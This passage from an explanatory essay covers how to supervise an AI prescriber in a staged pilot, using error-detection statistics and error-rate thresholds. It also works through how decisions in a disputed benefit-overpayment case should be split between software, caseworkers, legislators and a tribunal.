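The first 500 patients can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the true rate of serious mistakes is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is

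(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If an AI makes a serious mistake with a fraction *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no such mistakes in *n* patients falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if the physician finds no serious mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that it will make none with the first 500.

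The weekly samples may also take time to reveal a problem. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week and makes a mistake with two of them, and the physician checks 20 prescriptions at random. She has about a 19% chance of seeing a mistake that week, so on average she would need about five weeks to find one. She would do better to also follow up with every patient who reports a bad reaction or comes back with the same problem.

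The state should also consider the AI's error rate, not only the number of patients. If the physician had to correct ten of the first 100 prescriptions, reaching the 101st patient would not justify letting the AI prescribe without approval. To prevent this, a pilot can set a maximum error rate for moving to the next stage and another that triggers a return to the previous one.

### A disputed benefit debt

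Suppose a benefits agency tells a man that he owes $1,800. His former employer paid him $3,600 in March, while he was claiming benefits, and the software calculates an overpayment of 50 cents for every dollar he received from the employer. He replies that the money was back pay for work he did the previous autumn, before he made his claim. He adds that he is caring for his mother and can't afford to pay.

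His case raises several questions, and different people should answer them.

| Question | Who should decide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does back pay count when he earned it or when he received it? | Legislators, in public | People can reasonably disagree, and the answer affects everyone |
| Do the records suggest an overpayment, and how much? | Software, with regular audits | There are many cases, and others can check the arithmetic |
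| When did he do the work? | A caseworker, before the agency takes any money | The payment record may not show it |
| Should the agency reduce or cancel a genuine debt because of hardship? | A caseworker, within published rules | The answer depends on his circumstances and on how much they should count |
| Did the agency get any of this wrong? | An independent tribunal | The agency shouldn't have the last word on its own mistakes |

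The agency also needs to limit the number of cases to what its caseworkers can handle. Suppose it finds 20,000 mismatches a year but has enough caseworkers to review only 5,000 properly. The software could first check exact payment dates, which might explain 12,000 of the mismatches. The agency could drop another 3,500 that are worth less than the cost of a review. Caseworkers would then have time to review the remaining 4,500. If the agency instead billed all 20,000 people and waited for complaints, many of them would have to find its mistakes themselves, as happened under Robodebt.

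The agency should not collect the debt while it considers the man's reply, because he may need the money for rent and the agency can wait. If he finds a payslip showing that he did the work in October, and the law counts back pay as income for the period when he earned it, the caseworker can cancel the debt. She should also record why, so that the agency can change its software to include a question about back pay before it sends anyone else a bill.
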